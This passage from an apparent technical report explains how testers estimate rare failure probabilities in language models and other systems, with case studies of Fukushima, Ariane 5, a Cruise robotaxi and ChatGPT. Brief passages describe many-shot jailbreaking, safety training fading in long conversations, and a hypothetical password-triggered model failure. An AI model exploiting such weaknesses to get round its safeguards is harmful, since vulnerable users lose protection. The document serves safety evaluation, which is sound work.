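Let p(x) be the probability that the system produces outcome x, and let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it isn't. The failure probability P is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all outcomes. In *importance sampling*, the tester draws from a second distribution q, the *proposal*, under which failures are common. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

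P = Σ q(x) · [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x).

The estimate is the average of w(x)h(x) over samples from the proposal q, where the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x) is a density ratio. The tester can usually calculate this ratio because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes, whereas in recalibration the developer had to estimate such ratios.

Suppose that P is 10^−8 and that the proposal produces failures half the time, in the same proportions as the original system. Every failure then has a weight of 2 × 10^−8. A run of 100 samples contains about 50 failures, their weights add up to about 10^−6, and dividing by 100 gives an estimate of about 10^−8. The relative error is 10%, which would take ten billion samples to achieve by sampling the original system directly. A perfect proposal would produce only failures, and a single sample would give the exact answer, but building it requires knowing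 P.

If a proposal misses some of the failures, the estimate is too low and its reported error is misleadingly small. Suppose failures of kind A have a probability of 2 × 10^−9 and failures of kind B 8 × 10^−9. The proposal produces A half the time and B once in a million samples. A run of 1,000 samples then contains about 500 failures, almost certainly all of kind A, each with a weight of 4 × 10^−9. The tester reports a probability of 2 × 10^−9 with an estimated error of about 3%, but the true probability is 10^−8, five times as high.

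The method is still unbiased, meaning that the average estimate over infinitely many runs is correct. But about one run in 1,000 includes a failure of kind B, whose weight of 0.008 pushes the estimate to 800 times the true value, and the estimates from the other 999 are all too low. The effective sample size does not show this error, because the failures in those 999 runs have equal weights, as they would in an ideal sample.

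### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* keeps the original distribution and approaches the failure in stages. The tester needs a score s that rises as the system gets closer to failing, such as how near two cars come to each other. The tester then sets a series of levels L₁, L₂, …, L_K, the last of which counts as failure. The probability of reaching the last level is a product of conditional probabilities:

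P(s ≥ L_K) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_{K−1}).

Eight levels with a factor of 0.1 each give a probability of 10^−8. With N independent samples per level, the squared relative error of one factor is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1N), or 9/N. The squared errors of the eight factors add up to about 72/N. For a total relative error of 10%, this sum must equal 0.01, so N is 7,200 and the eight levels need about 58,000 samples altogether.

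That figure assumes the tester can draw independent samples that have already passed each level, which is the hard part. In practice, the tester discards the samples below the level and copies the survivors. The tester then makes a series of small random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that takes it back below the level and accepting the others at rates that preserve the original distribution. Copies of the same sample start out identical, so they need many changes before they are nearly independent.

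Splitting can also miss failures. If a model misbehaves only when a request contains an exact password, an almost correct password may not raise the score. The samples then move towards some other kind of failure, and the estimate leaves out the failures that the password triggers.

### From driving simulators to language models

Engineers and physicists used both methods long before anyone applied them to neural networks. In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often a complete driving system would crash in simulated highway traffic, and cut the testing effort by a factor of 2 to 20 compared with plain sampling. In 2019, Webb and colleagues used multilevel splitting to estimate the probability that adding random noise to a picture changes an image classifier's answer.

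The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, began studying this problem in language models because a model could behave catastrophically on inputs that nobody finds by searching. Its researchers hope to estimate this risk from the model's internal workings, without an example of the failure. They also suggest training a model to lower the estimate, which would extend the usual practice of training it on the failures that testers find.

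Whether a language model fails depends on chance in two ways, because users send different queries and the model can give different answers to the same query. An overall failure probability of 10^−8 could mean that every query has a one in 100 million chance of failing, or that one query in 100 million always fails and the rest never do. Sampling answers to a typical query would reveal the first kind of risk but not the second.

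### Unsafe copies of the target model

Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to a model's answers to one fixed query. Their proposal distribution is an unsafe version of the same model. Earlier research had found a direction in a model's activations that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and governs refusals. To create the unsafe version, Angell and colleagues partly remove this direction while the model writes, so it refuses less often.

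An answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the unsafe version makes each of 200 tokens 10% more likely than the original model does, the answer's weight is about 5 × 10^−9. Weights that vary by many orders of magnitude make the estimate noisy. To keep the two models close, the researchers blend their token probabilities and switch to the original model after the first part of the answer, so every later token has a ratio of 1.

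The *cross-entropy method* chooses the strength of the steering, the blend and the handover point. It samples answers under many random settings, reweights the harmful ones to match their probability under the original model, and picks the setting that makes those weighted answers most likely. Tuning uses a tenth of the queries, and the one resulting setting is then used for all of them.

For most of the 313 harmful questions, 1,000 directed samples gave about the same result as 10,000 ordinary ones. The paper reports that directed sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 are enough for probabilities around 10^−4, where 500 ordinary samples have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer. In a second experiment, on flattery and invented facts, the reduction was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two. The method needs access to the model's weights. It also requires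 scoring every answer under both models to calculate the density ratios, so it reduces computation by less than it reduces the number of samples.

### Reallocating samples while the model writes

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from molecular simulation that resembles splitting. The original model writes every token, so the method needs no proposal distribution. The procedure pauses at intervals, groups the unfinished answers, and copies or drops some so that each group has about the same number.

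Suppose there are 1,000 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and 990 look harmless while 10 look as if they might turn toxic. The procedure draws 500 copies from each group and splits the group's total weight equally among them, so each harmless copy has a weight of 0.00198 and each suspicious one 0.00002. If five of the suspicious copies end up toxic and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.00002, or one in 10,000. Without the copying, the ten suspicious answers would most likely have produced no toxic answer.

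The estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, but poor grouping makes it noisy. Liu and colleagues group early fragments by the model's internal activations, which can indicate how an answer will turn out before the text does. They group later fragments by the score of the classifier that defines the failure.

Their main test used TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, and a prompt that had about a 1.24 × 10^−5 probability of producing a toxic story. Each method had 40 runs of 14,336 samples. For three versions of weighted ensemble sampling guided by activations, the average over the runs differed from the reference probability by 1.0% to 4.3%. The average was off by 10.5% for Twisted SMC, a method that learns its proposal, and by 34.7% for Angell and colleagues' method.

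These figures do not establish a ranking. The reference value comes from about a million ordinary samples, which at that probability contain only 13 toxic stories, so its error is about 28%. Single runs of the three versions varied by 1.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. Judged by this variation, the best of them needed about half as many samples as plain sampling, and a version guided only by the toxicity score needed more than twice as many. The published spreads imply that both competing methods were also noisier than plain sampling. All of these methods were less likely than plain sampling to return zero. The two competing methods did so in about one run in eight or nine, and the three activation-guided versions in fewer than one in eleven, whereas plain sampling would have done so in about five runs out of six.

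Liu and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, with 1,024 samples per run. In the three categories in their main results, weighted ensemble sampling had relative errors of 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for Angell and colleagues' method, and took less time. But the model gave harmful answers to these prompts 0.25% to 3.8% of the time, often enough that averaging five plain sampling runs of the same size would give a relative standard error of 7% to 28%. This experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer directed sampling.

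Another experiment shows that a proposal can lead to a large underestimate when it misses part of the failure region. The researchers first defined a toxic story by a strict threshold, tuned each method to it, and then lowered the threshold without drawing new samples. The reference probability rose from 4.4 × 10^−5 to 2.9 × 10^−4. The two methods with proposals had been within 8% of the first figure but underestimated the second by about 60%. Weighted ensemble sampling guided by activations stayed within about 2%. A tester who noticed that the definition had changed could avoid the problem by tuning a new proposal, but an unforeseen kind of failure would have the same effect without warning.

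### Tilted distributions from statistical physics

Dorman and colleagues, who are physicists, make rare answers more common by reweighting the model's whole distribution. If φ(x) measures some property of an answer, the *tilted* distribution is

p(x) · e^(−λφ(x)) / Z(λ),

where Z(λ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A negative λ favours answers with a high φ. To sample from this distribution, the procedure cuts the current answer at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It always keeps an ending that moves φ in the favoured direction and sometimes keeps one that doesn't. This needs only the model's answers, so an outside researcher could run it on a commercial model.

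The researchers estimated how often TinyStories-8M writes text that a standard readability index rates as hard to read. They raised the tilt in ten steps in each direction and combined all the resulting samples with 200,000 ordinary ones, solving for the unknown constants Z(λ) at the same time. For comparison, they drew 4.2 million ordinary samples, which took about the same number of tokens (roughly 400 million). The tilted samples reached probability densities orders of magnitude lower than the ordinary ones could.

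### Rare inputs and activation-based estimation

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center studied rare queries instead. They had the model always output its most likely next token, varied the input at random, and estimated the probability that a random input produces a given token. They used small models with one, two and four layers, and established reference values by running about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight input distributions.

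One study compared two ways to estimate the probability that a model produces a rare token. Importance sampling over inputs searches for inputs that produce the token and weights them by how likely they were to occur. *Activation-based estimation* runs ordinary inputs, records the model's internal activations, and extrapolates from them to activations that would produce the token. Both were more accurate than plain sampling, and importance sampling was the more accurate of the two.

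The leading activation-based method, quadratic logit decomposition, splits each recorded activation into the part that favours the target token and everything else. It then pairs every first part with every second part, so 65,536 recorded activations give 4.3 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the token. The calculation treats the two parts as independent, but the data are prepared in a way that ensures only that they are uncorrelated. In practice, the method tends to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events.

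*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies multilevel splitting to activations, because splitting needs small random changes, which are hard to make to text but easy to make to a list of numbers. The score is the target token's lead over its strongest competitor, and the target becomes the top token when the lead reaches zero. At each level, the procedure keeps the best 40% of 2,000 activations, copies them, and moves every copy 900 times. Estimating a probability of 10^−9 this way takes about 23 levels, or some 40 million evaluations of the model's final step. This is far more evaluations than in the ideal calculation, although each takes much less compute than running the whole model.

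The moves follow a simple, heavy-tailed bell-shaped distribution fitted to the real activations, so errors in the fit carry over into the estimate. Some activations the procedure finds may not correspond to any possible text. Quadratic logit decomposition has the same weakness.

Parulekar and Liu tested the estimators on tokens with reference probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Importance sampling over inputs often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens and returned zero. Quadratic logit decomposition never returned zero, but its estimates were usually too high. Splitting was closer to the reference on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Depending on the estimator, errors varied by 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude across tokens, so a single estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

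### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

The best estimator depends on how we measure error. Squared error is a poor measure here because an estimate of zero for a true probability of 10^−8 has a squared error of only 10^−16, while an estimate that is twice a true probability of 10^−5 has a squared error a million times larger. Squaring the error of the logarithm gives the same penalty for being off by a given factor, however small the true probability, but it gives an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero.

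Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, it equals

P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1.

This error measure penalises underestimates more than overestimates and is also infinite when the estimate is zero. To avoid infinite errors, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A tester in the field could not make that adjustment, because the true probability is what they are trying to estimate.

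Parulekar and Liu's alternative is the integral

∫ (t − P)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from P to P̂.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. The exponent α sets how heavily the loss penalizes underestimates relative to overestimates. A value of 1.5 penalizes both about equally, and higher values penalize underestimates more. Weighting the loss by a further P^(α−2) makes it depend only on the relative error, apart from the small effect of ε. The table applies the formulas to a true probability of 10^−8, using the paper's value of ε for the balanced setting.

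| Estimate | Itakura–Saito loss | Parulekar and Liu's loss, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Ten times too low | 6.7 | 3.0 |
| Zero | infinite | about 103 |

In the balanced setting, splitting did better than all the other methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. With α at 2, which is close to the Itakura–Saito loss, quadratic logit decomposition did best because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu had corrected a bug in that method's published code, which improved its results.

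The paper calls its loss a *proper scoring rule*, which means that an honest estimate gets the best expected score. This is true of the integral, but the extra weight can make it false when the estimator is unsure. Suppose the true probability is equally likely to be 10^−5 or 10^−9, so the honest estimate is the average, 5 × 10^−6. With the weight included and α at 1.5, an estimate of 10^−7 gets the best expected score, even though it is 50 times lower. With α at 2, the weight equals 1 and the honest estimate scores best again. This gives a developer who cares more about missing a risk than about false alarms a second reason to prefer the higher setting.

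### Checking an estimate when the event hardly ever occurs

The most direct way to check directed sampling is to test it on failure probabilities just large enough to measure by plain sampling, and hope that it works equally well for smaller ones. The smallest probability that can be checked this way depends on the number of plain samples. Ten observed failures are enough to estimate a probability to within about 30%.

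| Work | What varies | Failure | Ordinary samples in the reference | Probability that gives ten failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Answers to a fixed query | Harmful answer | 10,000 per query | 10^−3 |
| Liu and colleagues, stories | Answers to a fixed prompt | Toxic story | 1 million | 10^−5 |
| Dorman and colleagues | Answers to a fixed prompt | Extreme readability score | 4.2 million | 2 × 10^−6 |
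| Parulekar and Liu | Inputs | One exact token | 4.3 billion | 2 × 10^−9 |

Even the largest reference sample is too small to give accurate estimates for the rarest tokens. At a probability of 10^−9, Parulekar and Liu expect about four hits in their 4.3 billion samples, which gives the reference estimate an error of about 48%. Part of the error measured for these tokens therefore comes from the reference itself.

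Some published estimates are far too small to confirm by ordinary sampling. For one request for ways to demean someone, Angell and colleagues estimated the probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 at 5 × 10^−12. For a slightly reworded version, they estimated 1.5 × 10^−3. The first estimate may be right, but importance sampling would also produce such a low figure if the unsafe version of the model gave harmful answers in words the original would almost never use, while the original was more likely to phrase them another way. If none of 10,000 ordinary answers were harmful, that would show only that the probability is below 3 × 10^−4, a limit 60 million times higher than the estimate. Higher estimates are easier to test, and when Angell and colleagues sampled ordinary answers to the rewordings their method rated most dangerous, harmful ones did appear sooner.

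Other checks don't require a true value. Dorman and colleagues ran several independent chains of samples, compared the variation between chains with the variation within them, and discarded the stages at which the chains disagreed. They calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly redrawing whole chains. They also recalculated every estimate using only the first half of each chain. In the far tail, some estimates changed by nearly their own size, so they consider those estimates reliable only to the right order of magnitude. In places, the changes were also about as large as the confidence intervals, so they concluded that longer chains would help more than additional ones.

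Checks of this kind detect noise and unfinished runs, but they cannot detect a kind of failure that every chain missed, because the chains would still agree. A tester can repeat the estimate with a different proposal or score. A large disagreement shows that at least one estimate is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both estimates may miss the same failures.

### Errors of the automatic judge

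Nobody can read millions of answers, so a classifier or another language model usually decides which ones count as failures. If this judge detects a share d of true failures and has a false positive rate of f, the probability that the tester actually measures is

d·P + f·(1 − P).

Suppose that one answer in a million is harmful, and that the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and one in 1,000 harmless ones. The measured probability is then about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from false alarms. More samples or a better proposal distribution would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error. To estimate a probability of 10^−8, the tester needs a judge whose false positive rate is well below 10^−8. By the 3/n bound, showing that the rate is no higher than 10^−8 takes 300 million harmless answers without a false alarm. Wu and Hilton's benchmark avoids the problem because a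 program can check without error which token came first.

Steering can amplify the effect of a judge's errors by concentrating the samples on answers that the judge overrates. Dorman and colleagues' readability index counts the characters in each word. The stories it rated hardest were often highly repetitive. One repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times within a single word, which the index treats as advanced vocabulary. A tester estimating how often the model writes at university level would partly have measured how often it repeats itself.

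The failure probability also depends on the cut-off score for counting an answer as a failure. Angell and colleagues count an answer as harmful if a small fine-tuned model scores it at least 0.75 out of 1, and they acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. In Liu and colleagues' test, lowering the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 raised the reference probability more than sixfold, with no change to the model or the prompt.

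People can correct false alarms with fairly little work, because directed sampling produces a manageable number of flagged answers. A reviewer reads them, and the tester adds up the weights of only those the reviewer confirms. This can lower the estimate substantially. In the audit of jailbreak answers described earlier, an automated grader had marked 40 answers as harmful, but only three contained something a person could act on. If the same share held here and the weights were equal, the estimate would fall by a factor of about 13.

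Failures that the judge misses are much harder to correct. The unflagged answers carry almost all of the original model's probability, so reviewing 1,000 of them is likely to reveal only harm that occurs in at least about one in 1,000 ordinary answers. If the judge doesn't recognise a rarer kind of harm, its score won't steer samples towards it, and the estimate will omit it however many samples the tester draws.

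## Reports of safety measures that met conditions outside their design range

Accident investigators start with a failure and reconstruct the conditions that caused it. These may be conditions that no tester had considered, whereas experiments and sampling methods rely on inputs that somebody collected or generated.

These reports describe two ways a safety measure can fail in unexpected conditions. It can be *inactive*, which leaves people about as exposed as they would be without it. A sea wall lower than the wave is inactive, and so is a classifier that gives an attack a low score. A measure can also make a *harmful response*, in which it does what its designers programmed and that action makes matters worse. Miss rates don't capture harmful responses, so the tester has to compare what happens with the measure to what would have happened without it.

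### Fukushima Daiichi: a wave above ground level

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant stood on Japan's Pacific coast. The ground around its first four reactors was about 10 metres above the reference sea level. Its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), estimated the highest likely tsunami several times before 2011.

| Date | Tsunami height | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 3.1 m | Level recorded at a nearby port after the 1960 earthquake in Chile |
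| 2002 | 5.7 m | Simulations of historical earthquakes |
| 2008 | Up to 15.7 m | Trial calculation that placed a large earthquake off Fukushima itself |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | The 2002 method with newer data |
| 11 March 2011 | About 14 to 15 m | The wave that arrived |

The first estimate used only a few decades of records. The simulations used a longer history, but were based on the assumption that large earthquakes would occur only where they had occurred before. TEPCO did not adopt the 2008 figure as a design height. It asked a committee of civil engineers to study the assumption behind that figure, and the committee had not finished when the tsunami struck.

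World Nuclear News' *Fukushima faced 14-metre tsunami* reports that TEPCO raised its estimate of the tsunami's height for the third time. Inspectors quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *IAEA* put the height at 49 feet, or 15 metres.

The 2011 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant's connections to the power grid. The reactors shut down automatically and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes later, the tsunami flooded the site. Most of the generators were in basements, along with much of the switchgear that distributed their power. Two air-cooled generators stood above the water but couldn't supply power because their switchgear had flooded. Only one of the plant's 13 generators, at unit 6, could still supply power, and it kept units 5 and 6 cool. Three of the other reactors melted down.

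The plant had backups for a generator that failed to start, but a single flood could disable nearly all of them. The theory of redundant layers describes this kind of shared failure, and more generators in the same basements would not have prevented it. The IAEA's *The Great East Japan Earthquake Expert Mission*, its report on a fact-finding visit in May and June 2011, concluded that defence in depth against tsunamis had been insufficient, although the designers had considered them.

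The flood stopped the generators, and it probably also triggered a safety measure at unit 1 that did harm. The reactor had an isolation condenser, a cooling system that works without pumps. Its valves were designed to close if the circuit that detects broken pipes lost power, so that radioactive steam could not escape through a break. The Japanese government's investigation committee concluded in its interim report of December 2011 that the flood had probably cut power to this circuit, which made the valves close. The pipes were intact, and the closure removed most of the reactor's remaining cooling. It is still uncertain how far some of the valves closed.

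Engineers can work out what a given depth of water would do to a nuclear plant, even though no one can test the plant against a real tsunami. The Japanese parliament's investigation commission reported in 2012 that TEPCO and its regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching ground level could cut all power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant. That finding did not depend on how likely such a wave was, so watertight doors or a generator on higher ground would have been useful even while experts disagreed about earthquakes. According to the International Business Times, *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the IAEA's later report on the causes, criticises TEPCO for taking no interim measures after its estimates rose, and the regulator for not requiring prompt action.

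### Ariane 5: a backup with the same fault

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds into its flight on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference systems, units that measure a rocket's position and movement and pass the data to the main computer. One was active and the other ran as a standby, ready to take over within a fraction of a second. Both used the same hardware and software, almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

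The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the accident to a failed number conversion. The software converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot hold anything above 32,767. The value had stayed within range on Ariane 4's path, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster, and about 37 seconds after the start of the flight sequence the value became too large to convert.

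The engineers had looked for errors of this kind and found seven variables that could cause one. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80% of capacity, reasoning that these values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this reasoning against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the source code contained no explanation for the missing protection, so outside reviewers were unlikely to notice it.

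The number came from a routine that aligns the unit before launch and serves no purpose after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, the routine kept running for 50 seconds so that the crew could restart a countdown that was halted late without waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the developers kept it because it had worked well before.

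The programmed response to the error destroyed the rocket. The specification required a unit to report any software exception, save the details and shut down its processor. The standby unit shut down first, and the active one followed within the next 72-millisecond data cycle. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits, the rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the air pressure tore the boosters loose. That triggered the self-destruct system, which worked correctly.

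Shutting down a unit makes sense after a random hardware fault, because the standby will almost certainly be healthy, but a design error affects both units at once. The Board notes that the rule switched off two healthy units that could have kept supplying their best estimates of the rocket's attitude. If the software had ignored the failed conversion, the rocket would have lost only a value it did not need.

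According to the Board, a ground test using Ariane 5's planned trajectory would have exposed the fault before launch. Engineers cannot reproduce a rocket's acceleration on a test bench, but they can feed a unit simulated accelerometer signals while a turntable imitates the rocket's rotation. The supplier had tested the unit rigorously against its physical environment, even beyond the conditions expected on Ariane 5, but never with the new trajectory.

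Simulations of complete flights were another opportunity to find the fault. The project first planned to run them with the real units and artificial sensor signals, but decided in 1992 to use software models of the units instead. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board accepted the technical reasons for the change but objected to the assumption that separate qualification and years of use on Ariane 4 had already validated the units. The Ariane 4 flights tested the software well, but under a different operational profile from Ariane 5's, so more of them would not have revealed the fault.

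### Cruise: a pull-over with a person under the car

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. After a collision, its cars either stopped where they were or pulled over out of traffic, depending on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. A car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, which pulling over helps prevent.

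On the night of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk and threw her in front of a Cruise car in the next lane. The engineering firm Exponent reconstructed the events in an analysis that Cruise (2024) published with a law firm's investigation.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The car's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision |
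| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane |
| −0.25 | The car sends its first braking and steering commands |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel rotation triggers another stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) between the two stops, at up to 7.7 mph. The collision software determined the location of the impact from where the car's sensors had last tracked the object. She was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could detect only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact and to make an emergency stop after a frontal one.

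Exponent identified an error in the car's map as a further cause. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, which would have counted as a completed pull-over, but the edge of that lane was in the wrong place on the map. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software followed its instructions using an incorrect description of the scene.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's recall notice, *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), says that such movement can increase the risk of injury or cause another crash. The car would have done less harm if its only post-collision routine had been to stay where it had stopped. A different safety measure, the check on wheel rotation, ended the dragging, though it identified neither the pedestrian nor the reason for the mismatch. Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi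 Crash* (2024) notes that without this check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

Exponent and Koopman disagree about whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent wrote in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's crash. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact, because the Nissan had hit her about two seconds before that point. Koopman argues that the car had time to stop if it had responded as soon as she entered its lane. He is right, but by a very small margin, because she landed at the last moment when braking could have prevented contact. His argument about the earlier signs of danger is stronger. The car had tracked a pedestrian who stopped in front of moving traffic, and it kept its speed after the Nissan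 struck her a few feet away.

There is no such dispute about the pull-over. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known that some impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. Koopman proposes that after such a crash, a car should not move again until a remote operator allows it. Here, operators connected to the car only after it had begun to pull over.

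Before the crash, Cruise cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that the defective collision software could contribute to a crash with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At those rates, a fleet with this defect has a 61% to 95% chance of driving five million miles without such a crash, so more driving was a poor way to find the problem.

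After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing old driving data and simulating comparable situations, and found that the fault could recur when a car hits a pedestrian who is low on the ground in its path. A developer could have simulated that situation earlier without foreseeing the Nissan's part in the crash, because people also trip and fall. Cruise then changed the software and stated that a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October. This addresses the known case but doesn't show whether the new rule also keeps cars standing in traffic when they should move.

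A developer has to weigh these risks against each other. Suppose pulling over prevents a serious injury after one collision in 500, but causes an equally serious one whenever somebody is trapped under the car. It does more good than harm only if the software misses a trapped person in fewer than one pull-over in 500. Estimating that share requires tests with people under and around the car, even if the manoeuvre works well in ordinary collisions.

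### ChatGPT: safeguards in long conversations

The evidence about ChatGPT comes from its developer's statements and from outside tests. It includes no accident investigation comparable to those in the other three cases. In August 2025, in *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards were more reliable in short, common exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might give a suicide hotline number when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI also wrote that its classifiers sometimes failed to block content because they underestimated its severity, and that it was adjusting their thresholds.

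A safeguard can become ineffective by fading in this way or because nobody acts on its alarms. In a lawsuit filed on the day of OpenAI's statement, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide alleged that the company's moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

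Long conversations would contain more failures even if the safeguards did not weaken, because they contain more answers. At a risk of 0.1% per answer, a conversation with 300 answers has a 26% chance of at least one failure. OpenAI described a rise in the risk per answer, which is worse. To measure that rise, a tester has to compare failure rates per answer early and late in the same conversations, because the share of conversations that contain a failure reflects both effects.

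In September 2025 OpenAI began sending some sensitive conversations to slower reasoning models and introduced parental controls. The following month it reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that an updated GPT-5 model behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations, using a test set built from real-world scenarios selected for a high likelihood of failure.

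A failure rate of up to one in 20 on hard cases is weak evidence of the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI also chose the conversations, defined the intended behaviour and used automated grading, so outsiders cannot check the result. Many people could still be affected. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which is 1.2 million people if the service has 800 million weekly users.

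An outside assessment in November 2025 supports the concern about length. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, and a Stanford Medicine laboratory tested ChatGPT and three other leading chatbots as teenagers might use them. The chatbots generally handled single, explicit messages about mental health well, but did much worse in long conversations. This assessment and OpenAI's measurements describe models from 2025, and developers would have to repeat the tests on each new model.

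OpenAI could have tested for the weakness before its announcement, because long conversations are a normal use of the product. Related research was also available. *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, published by Anthropic researchers in April 2024, showed that a model is more likely to answer harmful questions when the prompt is filled with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers such questions, and that the effect grows steadily with the number of dialogues. This is a deliberate attack, unlike a distressed person's conversation, but it showed that safety training tested on short prompts might not hold on long ones. The misuse probes trained on short prompts similarly missed attacks in very long ones.

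### Missing denominators and hindsight

Each of these cases shows that a particular failure can happen, and the three investigations also explain how it happened. The cases cannot be used to estimate a failure rate, because they were recorded when something went wrong and nobody writes a comparable report when a wall holds or a car pulls over safely. For the same reason, the proportion of inactive and harmful responses among them does not indicate how common either is.

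One event over a known distance gives only a rough estimate of the rate. One such crash in five million miles gives a 95% confidence interval from about one per 900,000 miles to one per 200 million. That interval assumes that the analyst chose the fleet and the period in advance. An analyst who picks Cruise because of its crash will tend to overestimate the rate.

Knowing the outcome also makes the warning signs look clearer than they were. Ariane's engineers left three variables unprotected, and only one caused a problem. The Board observes that reviews in a programme of that size successfully deal with thousands of potential failures. TEPCO's trial figure of 15.7 metres was close to the height of the real wave, but TEPCO had based it on a different and much smaller earthquake, so the match was partly luck. According to Koopman, Cruise employees used the phrase "insane hypothetical" when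 discussing whether a car could have tracked the pedestrian through such a crash.

The claim that a test would have caught the problem is strongest for Ariane, because the investigators reproduced the failure in simulation and the planned trajectory was available before launch. For Fukushima, engineers could confidently predict the effect of the water, but not how likely such a wave was. For Cruise, a test with a person lying in front of the car would probably have exposed the faulty impact detection, though the dragging on 2 October also depended on a map error.

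Reports also depend on which records survive. Ariane's telemetry carried detailed fault data only from the guidance unit that failed first, and investigators had to recover the other unit from the swamp and savanna around the launch site. TEPCO's *Arrival times of tsunami at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station site* explains that the clock in the offshore wave gauge had no automatic correction. The tsunami's exact arrival time matters because the parliamentary commission questioned whether the wave had disabled every generator or the earthquake had already damaged one.

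The organisation that files a report may also leave out the most important part. According to the US Department of Justice, Cruise's first written report to NHTSA did not mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian, although on the same day its employees gave the agency a video that showed the dragging. Cruise did not correct the omission in its next report, ten days after the crash, and later agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Anyone who compiled statistics from those two reports would have recorded that a pedestrian was struck after another driver's crash, but not that the car's own safety response had added to the harm.

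## What published safety assessments measure and claim

Developers of language models publish assessments called *system cards* when they release a model. These list test results and describe safeguards. A *safety case* goes further by giving a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the ability to give dangerous help. Once a model has that ability, the developer has to argue instead that the safeguards prevent such help.

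OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a model in the second position. Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the company's Critical level of cybersecurity capability, so its release depends on safeguards. The table gives five of the card's results.

| Safeguard | Test inputs | Number of tests | Harmful inputs missed | Harmless inputs refused | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
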